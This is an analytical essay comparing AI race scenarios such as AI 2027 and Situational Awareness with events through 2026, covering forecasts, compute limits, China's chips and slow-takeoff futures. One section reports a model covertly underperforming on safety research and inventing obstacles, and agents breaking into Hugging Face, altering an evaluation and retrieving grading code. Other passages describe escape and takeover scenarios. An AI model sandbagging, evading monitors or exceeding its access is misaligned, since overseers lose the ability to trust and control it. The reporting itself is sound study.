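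Supporters of a halt object to how soon Plan A gives AIs power, and one calls a handover in little more than a decade abhorrent. Another argues that any consortium strong enough to run Plan A could drop its safeguards, such as the privacy of conversations with AI, and keep the power for itself. One of the scenario's writers replies that several governments sharing power would be far less bad than a single world dictator, but accepts that a full halt might do better on this point.

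Both plans let the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but they differ over whether to build expert-level AIs first. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in ten years, but that a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed plausibly could in a few. If he is right, a halt could end before alignment is solved. But those AIs need the chips that make a collapse so dangerous, so the choice depends on whether a halt or MACD is more likely to last.

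### Agreed limits in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading American companies were themselves asking for limits. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

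On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, turned this into a broader principle. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A commentary with the same title as OpenAI's piece (Downes, 2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but limits that rise with confidence will restrain a company only if someone else judges whether that confidence is justified.

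The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait and delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Lifland's team estimates that the longer wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Delaying the pretraining run would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when he wants the car to stop. Lifland's team wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate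 Plan A or Plan S.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal for shared measures but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

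Kaplan also thinks companies could evade such a limit by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose. Forethought sees a larger version of this danger in Plan A's growing stock of chips. A limit on loss would also be harder to enforce between states than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips but would need access to a rival's models to check its reported loss.

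## The dated predictions checked against events

How urgently the two governments need an agreement depends partly on whether AI is advancing as fast as the scenarios say. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* make dated predictions, so readers can check them against events. The technical forecasts have been fairly accurate so far, though many came true later than predicted. The forecast that China would commit to the AI race in 2026 has failed. The predicted theft of Agent-2, cyberattacks and military moves around Taiwan aren't due until 2027.

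### How the team graded 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the scenario's first nine months in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the story reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value only in October, taking about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third.

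They put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories. A plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75 percent, but seven were about computing power, which they consider less informative than predictions about what AI can do.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published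 by mistake. The second comparison seems fairer because readers saw that curve.

The scenario also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but the team now estimates that the real leader was at most two months ahead. This error matters more to the plot than slower-than-predicted benchmark progress, because close American rivals would discourage the leader from slowing down even if China dropped out of the race.

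In August the team raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench. The team's largest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the team had chosen to measure it.

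### What outsiders made of the record

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of AI's real-world abilities. The team itself estimated that AI's contribution to research speed was only 17 percent of what it had predicted. One of the scenario's writers replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast, which is some evidence that customers found the models useful.

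*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) describes an independent project based in Hamburg that follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In April 2026 the project counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were only beginning to show evidence, and 9 were not yet testable. If the predictions in the first three groups count as successes, the scenario scores 27 out of 53, or 51 percent, with those last 22 included and 27 out of 31, or 87 percent, without them. Both scores include "on track" predictions, which are judgements about events that haven't happened yet, so neither is a success rate in the usual sense.

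Other forecasters also misjudged this period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, who also expected faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred (88 percent by the end of 2025, against an actual 81) but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it. *AI 2027* made the less common mistake of expecting progress to be too fast, and its error of roughly a quarter in the pace is small compared with the disagreement among experts.

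### The entries for 2026

| Predicted in *AI 2027* | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast early in the year and 1.9 times by the end | METR's findings imply that AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November | Ahead, if METR is right |
| The leading company earns $35 billion over the year | OpenAI was at about $25 billion a year in spring; leading companies' revenue later passed the forecast | On time or early |
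| The world's active AI computing costs $1 trillion | Investment and borrowing grew very quickly | Right direction |
| AI becomes a good hacker, and an outstanding one in early 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws by April | About a year early |
| Companies can keep out top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | The team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI could not | Miss |
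| The market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Young people lost ground in exposed jobs in some studies | Partly right |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Data centres became an issue in the midterm elections | Partly right |
| The Pentagon quietly expands its AI contracts late in the year | It had signed large contracts in 2025 and fought publicly with Anthropic in February | Early |
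| China starts merging its AI research and pooling its chips | It did neither | Miss |

The measure of how much AI speeds up research changed the most. In February it was the scenario's weakest measure, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. By November the team thought the speed-up was ahead of schedule. Such a large swing within a year suggests that the speed-up is hard to measure as well as growing fast.

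The spending prediction is hard to check because the scenario's $1 trillion is the cost of all AI computing in use, not one year's investment. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). That borrowing fits the kind of boom the scenario predicted, but it doesn't show whether the $1 trillion figure was right.

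*AI 2027 Tracker* argues that the hacking result shows risks arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview learned to find flaws through its training in programming and reasoning, without being trained specifically for that task. But hacking is itself an ability, so the result may just mean that AI improves unevenly. The result still affects the story's order of events, because hacking may alarm a government well before any company has automated its research.

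The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. The scenario predicted both turmoil for junior programmers and new work for people who manage AI, so neither finding refutes it, though "turmoil" is vague enough that the prediction would be hard to refute.

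Opposition appeared in election campaigns rather than in a mass march. The annual State of AI Report graded its own forecast of a backlash against data centres as partly correct. Data centres became a campaign issue, but the report had also predicted that the backlash would affect the election results. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded after the midterms that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

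### Technical success and the geopolitical plot

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still considers two of the scenario's figures for China reasonable. It keeps the estimate that the country has 12 percent of AI computing, and says a lag of about six months seems basically right. One index put the lag at four months, but the team thinks that is too short because no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos Preview. Both figures largely assumed that things would stay as they were, whereas the predictions that required China's leaders to change course failed. One of these was that almost half of the country's AI computing would be working for a DeepCent-led collective. The team graded its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as a miss.

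A good record on benchmarks and revenue can't make up for that. Suppose a reader begins with even odds on whether Beijing is going to race for AGI. If technical progress would have been equally fast either way, seeing it happen leaves the odds unchanged. The missing merger does change them. If a China that was going to race had a 40 percent chance of merging its companies by the end of 2026, and a China that wasn't would never do so, the chance that it will race is now

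0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.38

The drop is real but not large, because a late start remains possible. Technical progress could also frighten Chinese leaders into starting sooner, but then the scenario would have been right about their motive and wrong about how soon they would act on it. A late start would give DeepCent less time to pool its chips before OpenBrain automated its own research, so a two-month gap in 2027 would be harder to believe.

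The defence entry is weak evidence for the same reason. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the story. Armed forces buy useful software whether or not their government expects an intelligence explosion. The contracts would be stronger evidence for the plot if they had given officials control over how the companies develop their models.

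### Two incidents that resemble Agent-4

In the scenario, Agent-4 secretly does poor work on alignment research. OpenAI reported something partly similar in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was called safety research and about 16 percent otherwise. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

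The finding matches the scenario in that the model didn't disclose that it was doing worse, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning. The apparent motive is different. Agent-4 sabotages research to make its successor loyal to itself, whereas Astra's drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The company didn't find the exact cause of the drop. The finding supports the scenario's claim that a model can quietly withhold effort from safety work, but it isn't evidence of a plan to take power.

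In the other incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents later ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

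In both cases, copies of a model coordinated against their developer's controls. But the real agents were already in a hacking exercise, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That goal is much narrower than Agent-4's and didn't require months of patience or concealment. It is still worrying, because a model that will break into another company to learn how it is scored might do worse when more is at stake.

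The political responses also differed from the story, in which federal officials gain a say in running OpenBrain after a memo about Agent-4 leaks. OpenAI itself published its finding about Astra, and California sued the company after the break-in, alleging inadequate safeguards. Neither incident led to federal officials gaining a say in running OpenAI.

### *Situational Awareness* after two years

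Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 show much the same pattern as *AI 2027*'s.

| Predicted in *Situational Awareness* | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | GPT-5.4 scored about 83 percent on GDPval, a test of professional work | Hit |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | An audit in June 2025 found this roughly supported | On track |
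| A data centre for AI draws one gigawatt in 2026 | Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts for computing equipment in September | Hit |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | The most generous estimate in March was $60 billion | Miss |
| Freely available models fall far behind | The best were three to six months behind | Disputed |

The results on GDPval and effective compute come from *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as still open and two as too early to judge. The third prediction on track concerns investment, which Aschenbrenner expected to reach $1 trillion a year worldwide by 2027. Investment has run ahead of his projections. Epoch AI supplied the estimate for Colossus 2, which probably uses more than a gigawatt once cooling is included.

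In *How did Leopold do* (2026), Jamie Harris called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had noticed that OpenAI's revenue was doubling every six months and extended the trend from an expected $10 billion in early 2025, which he called a naive extrapolation. One reader pointed out that missing by less than a factor of two isn't bad. Claude did most of the analysis for Harris's review and much of the research and drafting for the scorecard, so the two aren't fully independent checks.

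The scorecard marks as "wrong" only the idea that secret algorithms would give America a lasting advantage while open models faded. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only months behind and much cheaper. According to the scorecard, secrecy therefore delays China's access to the technology but doesn't prevent it. The verdict is to be reopened if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models. A critic answered that open models were still too far behind to make a race less urgent. The critic has a point by the scenarios' own reasoning, because a gap of three to six months is small only if progress stays near its usual pace.

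Readers of Harris's review disagreed about whether the predicted race with China exists. One saw no sign of it. A respondent noted that Chinese companies had become more competitive but agreed there was little evidence of a state push for scale. Another reader doubted that evidence of espionage would be public yet, so this part of the forecast remains unproven.

### The team's changing timelines

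Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when work on it began. By publication, the team's medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, with 2027 as the most likely year. The medians moved later during 2025, which some news reports treated as a reversal. The team published a correction in January 2026, which shows gradual rather than dramatic shifts, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki.

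At that point Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. The team defines an automated coder as AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028 in April, and that Lifland's forecast became earlier by a similar amount. By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

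One of the August calculations shows how sensitive such dates are. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the gain above normal speed, then 1, would double every five months until it reached 19. That takes a little over four doublings:

log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

The resulting date is May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. The staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they always exaggerate to the same degree, this would affect the trend in their estimates less than the level.

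METR's report on Anthropic then led all the forecasters to expect earlier dates. In August Lifland had written that his old forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the model's earlier date. In November he and his colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a successful pause would leave them untested.

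Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. He also thought much of the evidence had been available for months. If so, the sudden change in November reflects how slowly forecasters had reacted as well as how quickly AI was improving.

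Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. In a conversation that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both thought that governments needed a plan even if the chance was only 20 percent, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty.

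## How the stories change if AGI takes longer

If Erdil's forecast proves more accurate than Kokotajlo's, the United States and China will reach AGI in the 2030s, with different leaders and chips, and perhaps with a different country ahead. Recent measurements make that less likely than it seemed a year ago. But a war, a shortage of money or a deliberate slowdown like the one in *AI 2040* could still cause a long delay. A delay would make some steps of *AI 2027*'s plot less severe and others more severe, depending partly on the kind of delay.

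### A late start and a slow takeoff

With a late start, AI automates its own research in, say, 2033 instead of 2027, but the intelligence explosion is just as fast. With a slow takeoff, AI takes years to get from AGI to superintelligence, whenever it reaches AGI. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander measures takeoff as the time between AGI and an AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year. Takeoff might be slow because limits on training data make it easier to improve AI within the human range than beyond it, and because an AI can be far better than experts at most of a job and still fail at one essential part.

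A late start mainly changes who is ahead, because six extra years are enough to build chip factories and power stations. A slow takeoff makes a lead worth less. In *AI 2027*, a two-month lag eventually puts DeepCent more than eight years behind in algorithmic research. If AI never more than tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research, the same lag would put DeepCent at most six months behind. A slow takeoff would also give governments longer to react. OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months, which is less than the one or two years needed to prepare the monitoring technology for the deal in *AI 2040*.

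*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025) has AI fully automate coding in January 2033, then splits into two branches that differ in how fast AI progresses from there. In the fast branch, researchers and their AIs find algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data, and superintelligence arrives by the end of summer 2033. The United States leads throughout but loses control of its AI. In the slow branch, AIs learn on the job from the people who use them, and superintelligence takes until June 2035. China builds it first and keeps control of it.

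In Dean's view, a fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more compute, but leaves little time to solve alignment. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up on chips and use its larger supply of robots and workers, and gives everyone more time for safety research. He doesn't think China is naturally better at controlling AI. Dean wrote the scenario in three days and considers the endings its weakest part. Events have moved faster than in his story, where AI makes research 40 percent faster in early 2030. Lifland's team estimated that the actual speedup was 70 percent in November 2026.

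In L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, AGI arrives early but the takeoff is slow. By 2026 most reasonable observers would call the best AI a working AGI, and in 2028 Anthropic has superhuman AI programmers and mathematicians. This doesn't set off an intelligence explosion, because experiments are expensive and the AIs have only ordinary judgement about which ones to run. One reader complained that progress seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that the AIs keep getting smarter, but by then hardly anything is held back by a lack of intelligence. Robot builders, for instance, need data, raw materials, energy, land and legal permission. The two disagree mainly about how fast automated factories could copy themselves. In the story, robot capacity grows about fourfold a year in the early 2030s, while the reader expects a robot economy that grows as fast as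 grass within a year or two of such AI.

### Whether China catches up on chips and power

Delay would change China's chip shortage more than any other part of *AI 2027*. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* focuses on lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the best machines for this, and Dean estimates that China was about 15 years behind it in 2023. ASML spent around $30 billion on research between 2000 and 2024. In the story, two Chinese efforts each spend more than $10 billion a year, take apart ASML's older machines and hire its former staff. By early 2031, they can mass-produce chips with extreme ultraviolet light, the most advanced method in use today.

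Allowing for quality, China goes from producing a tenth as much compute as the Western supply chain to producing half as much in six years. That means gaining about 31 percent a year on its rivals, so the remaining gap would close in

ln 2 / ln 1.31 ≈ 2.6 years

In the slow branch, China takes the lead in early 2034. Chips that provide an H100's worth of computing power cost $500 in China and $2,500 in the United States, partly because Chinese suppliers take almost no profit. American companies spend two to three times as much but get fewer chips.

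This timetable is probably too quick. After talking to experts, Dean came to see only about a 30 percent chance of China moving so fast. The starting gap may also be wider than the story assumes. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei is producing one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year, and a gap of that size would take 12 years to close at the story's rate. The comparison is rough because it leaves out other Chinese and Western chipmakers, but it suggests that China would make only about a third as much compute as the West in 2034. On that estimate, the United States would still be ahead on chips if AGI arrived in the early 2030s, though by much less than today.

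China's lead in electricity matters less than it seems. One reader of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* calculated that running a $20,000 chip in Texas on solar power almost around the clock would require about $500 of panels and $3,600 of batteries, together roughly a fifth of the chip's price. Power holds a country back only if it can't get permission or equipment to build. This happens to the United States in the story, because too few cheap solar panels arrive and gas turbines take two or three years to deliver. By 2028 American companies are building more compute abroad than at home.

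Export controls lose much of their value if AGI comes late. They slow China down at once, but they also give Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to replace foreign suppliers. A government that expected AGI in 2027 would tighten the controls despite this. One that expected it in 2035 would have to consider whether they might leave China with a complete chip industry of its own just as the contest is decided. Washington hadn't settled the matter by September 2026, when CNAS (2026) listed whether and how to restrict China's access to advanced chips among the decisions pending before Xi's visit.

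### Theft, leaks and more countries at the front

A single theft would matter less in a longer race. In *AI 2027*, China has one chance to steal a model and takes it shortly before AI research accelerates. Over ten years, companies would have time to secure their model weights, but researchers would also change jobs and talk, which would spread secrets without theft. In the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, Chinese spies learn of a new training method first, and within months several Chinese and American companies invent it independently.

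Faster progress towards AGI makes theft more tempting but also harder. In the fast branch, Chinese spies have the exact code behind the American model, but reproducing the model would take more than six months of training on huge amounts of user data. Beijing considers stealing the weights, but has no quick way to do so until the company puts the model on its less secure servers around the world. An American company that had built its data centres abroad because it lacked power at home would be easier to steal from, and in the story Chinese spies succeed more often there.

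More countries could also reach the frontier of AI. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and three European. It calls the AI world bipolar for now, but warns that American strategy has to allow for uncertainty about how power will be spread among states and companies. With more countries near the frontier, any one country would find it harder to dominate, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing would no longer cover everyone who could undermine it. Small groups would also gain access to advanced models. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, by 2030 anyone who knows where to look can find a model that will design a pandemic.

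### Elections and the missing shock

*AI 2027* takes place within one American presidential term. Before 2034, Americans will elect a president twice and Xi Jinping will turn 80, so in a later crisis both governments could be very different from today's. Voters would also have time to notice how AI was affecting them.

In the slower scenarios, however, voters don't end the race. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, AI is the most important issue in the 2032 election and unemployment is about 10 percent. The winner makes it harder to replace workers with AI and restricts companion apps, but the AI companies keep most of their freedom. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, Congress reserves the sale of household robot services for small local businesses, so that people can live off the income. In both scenarios, the US government makes concessions to keep the public calm and continues to compete with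 China. Dean says he could only guess at the chance that unemployment will lead to a slowdown, and perhaps to coordination with China.

A slow takeoff would also make a state takeover less likely, because it might never produce the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on. In L Rudolf L's story, Anthropic's leaders tell the president and other officials in late 2027 that they have built AGI. The officials can't see what is special about it. AI had automated most programming a year earlier, and many officials thought that was the event people had been warning about. They influence the companies through contracts and building permits but don't take them over.

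This removes one cause for alarm in Beijing, but it also leaves nobody clearly in charge. By 2040 AIs make nearly all the important decisions in the story, and company owners and government leaders no longer understand what is happening. Rivalry with China is one of the main reasons they allow this, since neither country dares to let the other build robots faster. A reader of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* expected something similar if AIs gradually learned to learn on the job, with no clear threshold until it was too late.

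### Sabotage when the United States is losing

Each act of sabotage achieves less in a slow takeoff, but there is time for more of them. A one-month delay is 11 percent of the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* and 3 percent of the 29-month takeoff in the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. The attacker has to attack repeatedly, and every attack gives the victim another reason to retaliate.

In that branch, the two countries quietly sabotage each other until late 2034, when Washington decides it is losing and takes less care to avoid detection. China discovers the attacks, blockades Taiwan and strikes back through its spies in American companies. In 2035 the United States sends smuggled drones and military robots against data centres inside China, but it can't stop the final training run. It then threatens missile strikes, but China's superintelligence has built a defence that can stop even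 nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

Here the country that fears decline is the United States, which most of the other texts expect to win. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* discuss what a desperate China might do, but a desperate America is easier to imagine if AGI arrives later. The United States has more nuclear weapons than China and, as Stokes's proposals show, some American analysts already want officials to plan strikes on data centres.

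One reader thought the American surrender came too easily. The losing side would also have superhuman AI, though not the best, and could use it to design cheap weapons that no defence could reliably stop. The reader compared this to 1994, when the United States decided against attacking North Korea's nuclear sites because North Korean artillery could have destroyed Seoul. North Korea was still the weaker side, but the artillery gave it time to build nuclear weapons. If the reader is right, a slow takeoff probably ends with two superintelligent powers that can each ruin the other. This ending is more convincing than the surrender, because the losing side has two years' warning.

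### Taiwan without the chip monopoly

By the mid-2030s, the United States would probably make many more of its own chips, so China would gain less from blockading Taiwan and would still risk a war. In *AI 2027*, more than 80 percent of the United States' new AI chips come from Taiwan, while in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China's blockade cuts the supply of new chips by 40 percent. If American compute would otherwise double in a year, losing 80 percent of the new chips would leave it 40 percent short at the end of that year, and losing 40 percent would leave it 20 percent short.

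But Washington would also have less reason to defend Taiwan. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, Beijing puts off the question of Taiwan until the mid-2030s because it expects a milder reaction once America no longer depends on Taiwanese chips. Slower progress toward AGI therefore weakens its link to Taiwan without making the island safer. An invasion that nobody resisted would be a disaster for Taiwan even if it kept the superpowers out of a war.

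*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* reverses the usual order by having the destruction of TSMC cause the delay. OpenBrain still has the world's largest computing cluster, but can't train a model more than about ten times larger than its current ones. New chip factories will take over four years to build even on the most optimistic estimates, so compute can't grow much for about five years. The two countries keep racing, each trying to build the world's largest chip factory, and China pools its resources to overtake the United States. The timeline is "optimistic" in that losing the factories postpones AGI without anyone having to agree to a pause.

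### Five futures, from stalemate to takeoff

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures, each with two endings. The futures differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. Their main stories end between 2028 and 2032, so they are more useful for studying a slow takeoff than one that starts late.

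| Future | How AI develops | What becomes of the US–China rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Companies run short of good training data by 2026 | Officials stop expecting a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades |
| Big AI | Agents do complex work under human supervision | Export controls keep China behind, and three American companies become the greater worry for other governments |
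| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own development and an agent escapes | Both countries restrict new releases, which leads to a licensing treaty or to a pause that erodes |
| Arms Race | Both states run military AI projects | China moves against Taiwan in 2028, which leads to open war or to a nuclear standoff and a truce |
| Take-off | AI almost fully automates AI research by 2028 | The two stay nearly level, and AIs end up running most of the world |

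In Plateau and Big AI, the rivalry cools because neither government thinks AI will decide a war. This supports the view that the crisis depends on governments believing that AI could give one side a decisive lead. However, Plateau has already failed as a forecast, because it describes progress levelling off by late 2026, when METR was measuring an acceleration.

The Diplomacy story shows how a partial deal can go wrong. An agent called Nova copies itself out of its company in 2027 and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. The scare leads to a hotline between the two presidents, and in 2029 they agree not to let companies release more capable models. They choose this limit because each side can check whether the other is complying, but research inside the companies continues. In the worse ending, outside scientists can't study the most dangerous models because nobody has released them.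 In 2031 the United States allows a twelve-month trial of AI researchers in secure data centres, and Beijing does the same within days.

*Arms Race* follows *AI 2027* closely, down to the stolen weights and the Chinese AI zone, but China doesn't accept its decline. In July 2028 it offers a pause, with an implied threat to Taiwan, and Washington refuses because it couldn't check that China was complying. A month later China acts. In the less violent ending, the two countries sign a truce before they have a way to monitor it, then devise one that stations European auditors at data centres and chip factories. They have to avoid war for two more years, until new tamper-proof chips can replace the old ones. If inspectors had been given those two years before the crisis, Washington would have lost its stated reason for refusing the pause.

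### What extra years are good for

People who welcome delay expect governments to use it to build such monitoring, and scientists to make progress on alignment. Several powers might also grow strong enough that none could dominate the others. In the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a decade of safety research proves useful because companies are still using the same basic kind of AI. In the fast branch, new algorithms arrive with almost no research on how to align them, so the leading company's leaders face the same problem as OpenBrain's despite having had six more years. The company spends about two months working on alignment, then starts training because it fears that its competitors have found or stolen the same method.

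Those who fear delay expect it to bring China level and to prolong the period in which someone might attack. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, cutting a leader's known margin over a bitter enemy from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts its precautions from 30 percent of the full level to 5 percent. Time adds its own danger. Suppose a short crisis carries a 15 percent risk of war, while a slow one lasts ten years with a 2 percent risk each year. The slow crisis is slightly worse:

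1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The longer crisis would be as safe as the short one only if the annual risk fell to about 1.6 percent. Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether it would fall that far. If Kreps is right that the uncertain years before AGI are the most dangerous, a later arrival adds more of those years, but Brundage's concern about speed is a reason to want a slow takeoff.

The case for a slow takeoff is stronger than the case for a late start. A slow takeoff makes small leads less decisive, so each side has less to fear even if the race is level, and it gives them more time to renegotiate as power shifts. A late start has neither effect. The worst combination would be an intelligence explosion that began after China had caught up, because leads would then be small but still decisive. Take-off comes closest to this combination. In it, the two governments avoid war, but in one ending they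 lose control to their AIs.

Slow progress can also speed up near the end. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the United States is only four months behind when China completes its superintelligence, but by then four months is a huge gap. Governments may also waste the extra time. The two countries hold a summit in late 2033 and agree to keep people in control of military AI and to ban some uses in biology and chemistry. Both secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is doing so. In Diplomacy, experts begin work on verification in September 2026, but it still isn't ready in early 2029, when the two presidents need it.

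## Whether publishing race stories encourages the race

Whether the two governments race depends partly on what each believes about the other, and a widely read scenario can change those beliefs. Critics argue that *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and similar texts therefore help cause the race they describe. Hanania raised this possibility about Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*.

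The charge is that race stories can help start the race they describe. American officials read that China is racing to AGI, or soon will be, and accept this as fact. Safety rules and pauses then look riskier, because China might use the time to pull ahead, so the officials drop them and announce that America must win. Chinese officials take the announcements, and perhaps the stories too, as proof of hostile plans and start racing. This makes the claim about China true, even if it was false when the writer made it.

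Katzke and Futerman's payoffs show how a story could change a decision. In the version where shared restraint is worth 10 and winning alone is worth 9, an American official should hold back only if China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If a story lowers the official's estimate from 60 to 40 percent, the official chooses to race, although nothing in China has changed. But the story may also persuade the official that the winner would probably lose control of its AI. If that cuts the value of winning alone from 9 to 5, the threshold falls to 17 percent, and the official holds back even with an estimate of 40 percent. *AI 2027* contains both messages, so its effect depends on which one readers remember.

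### The charge that the race is a fiction

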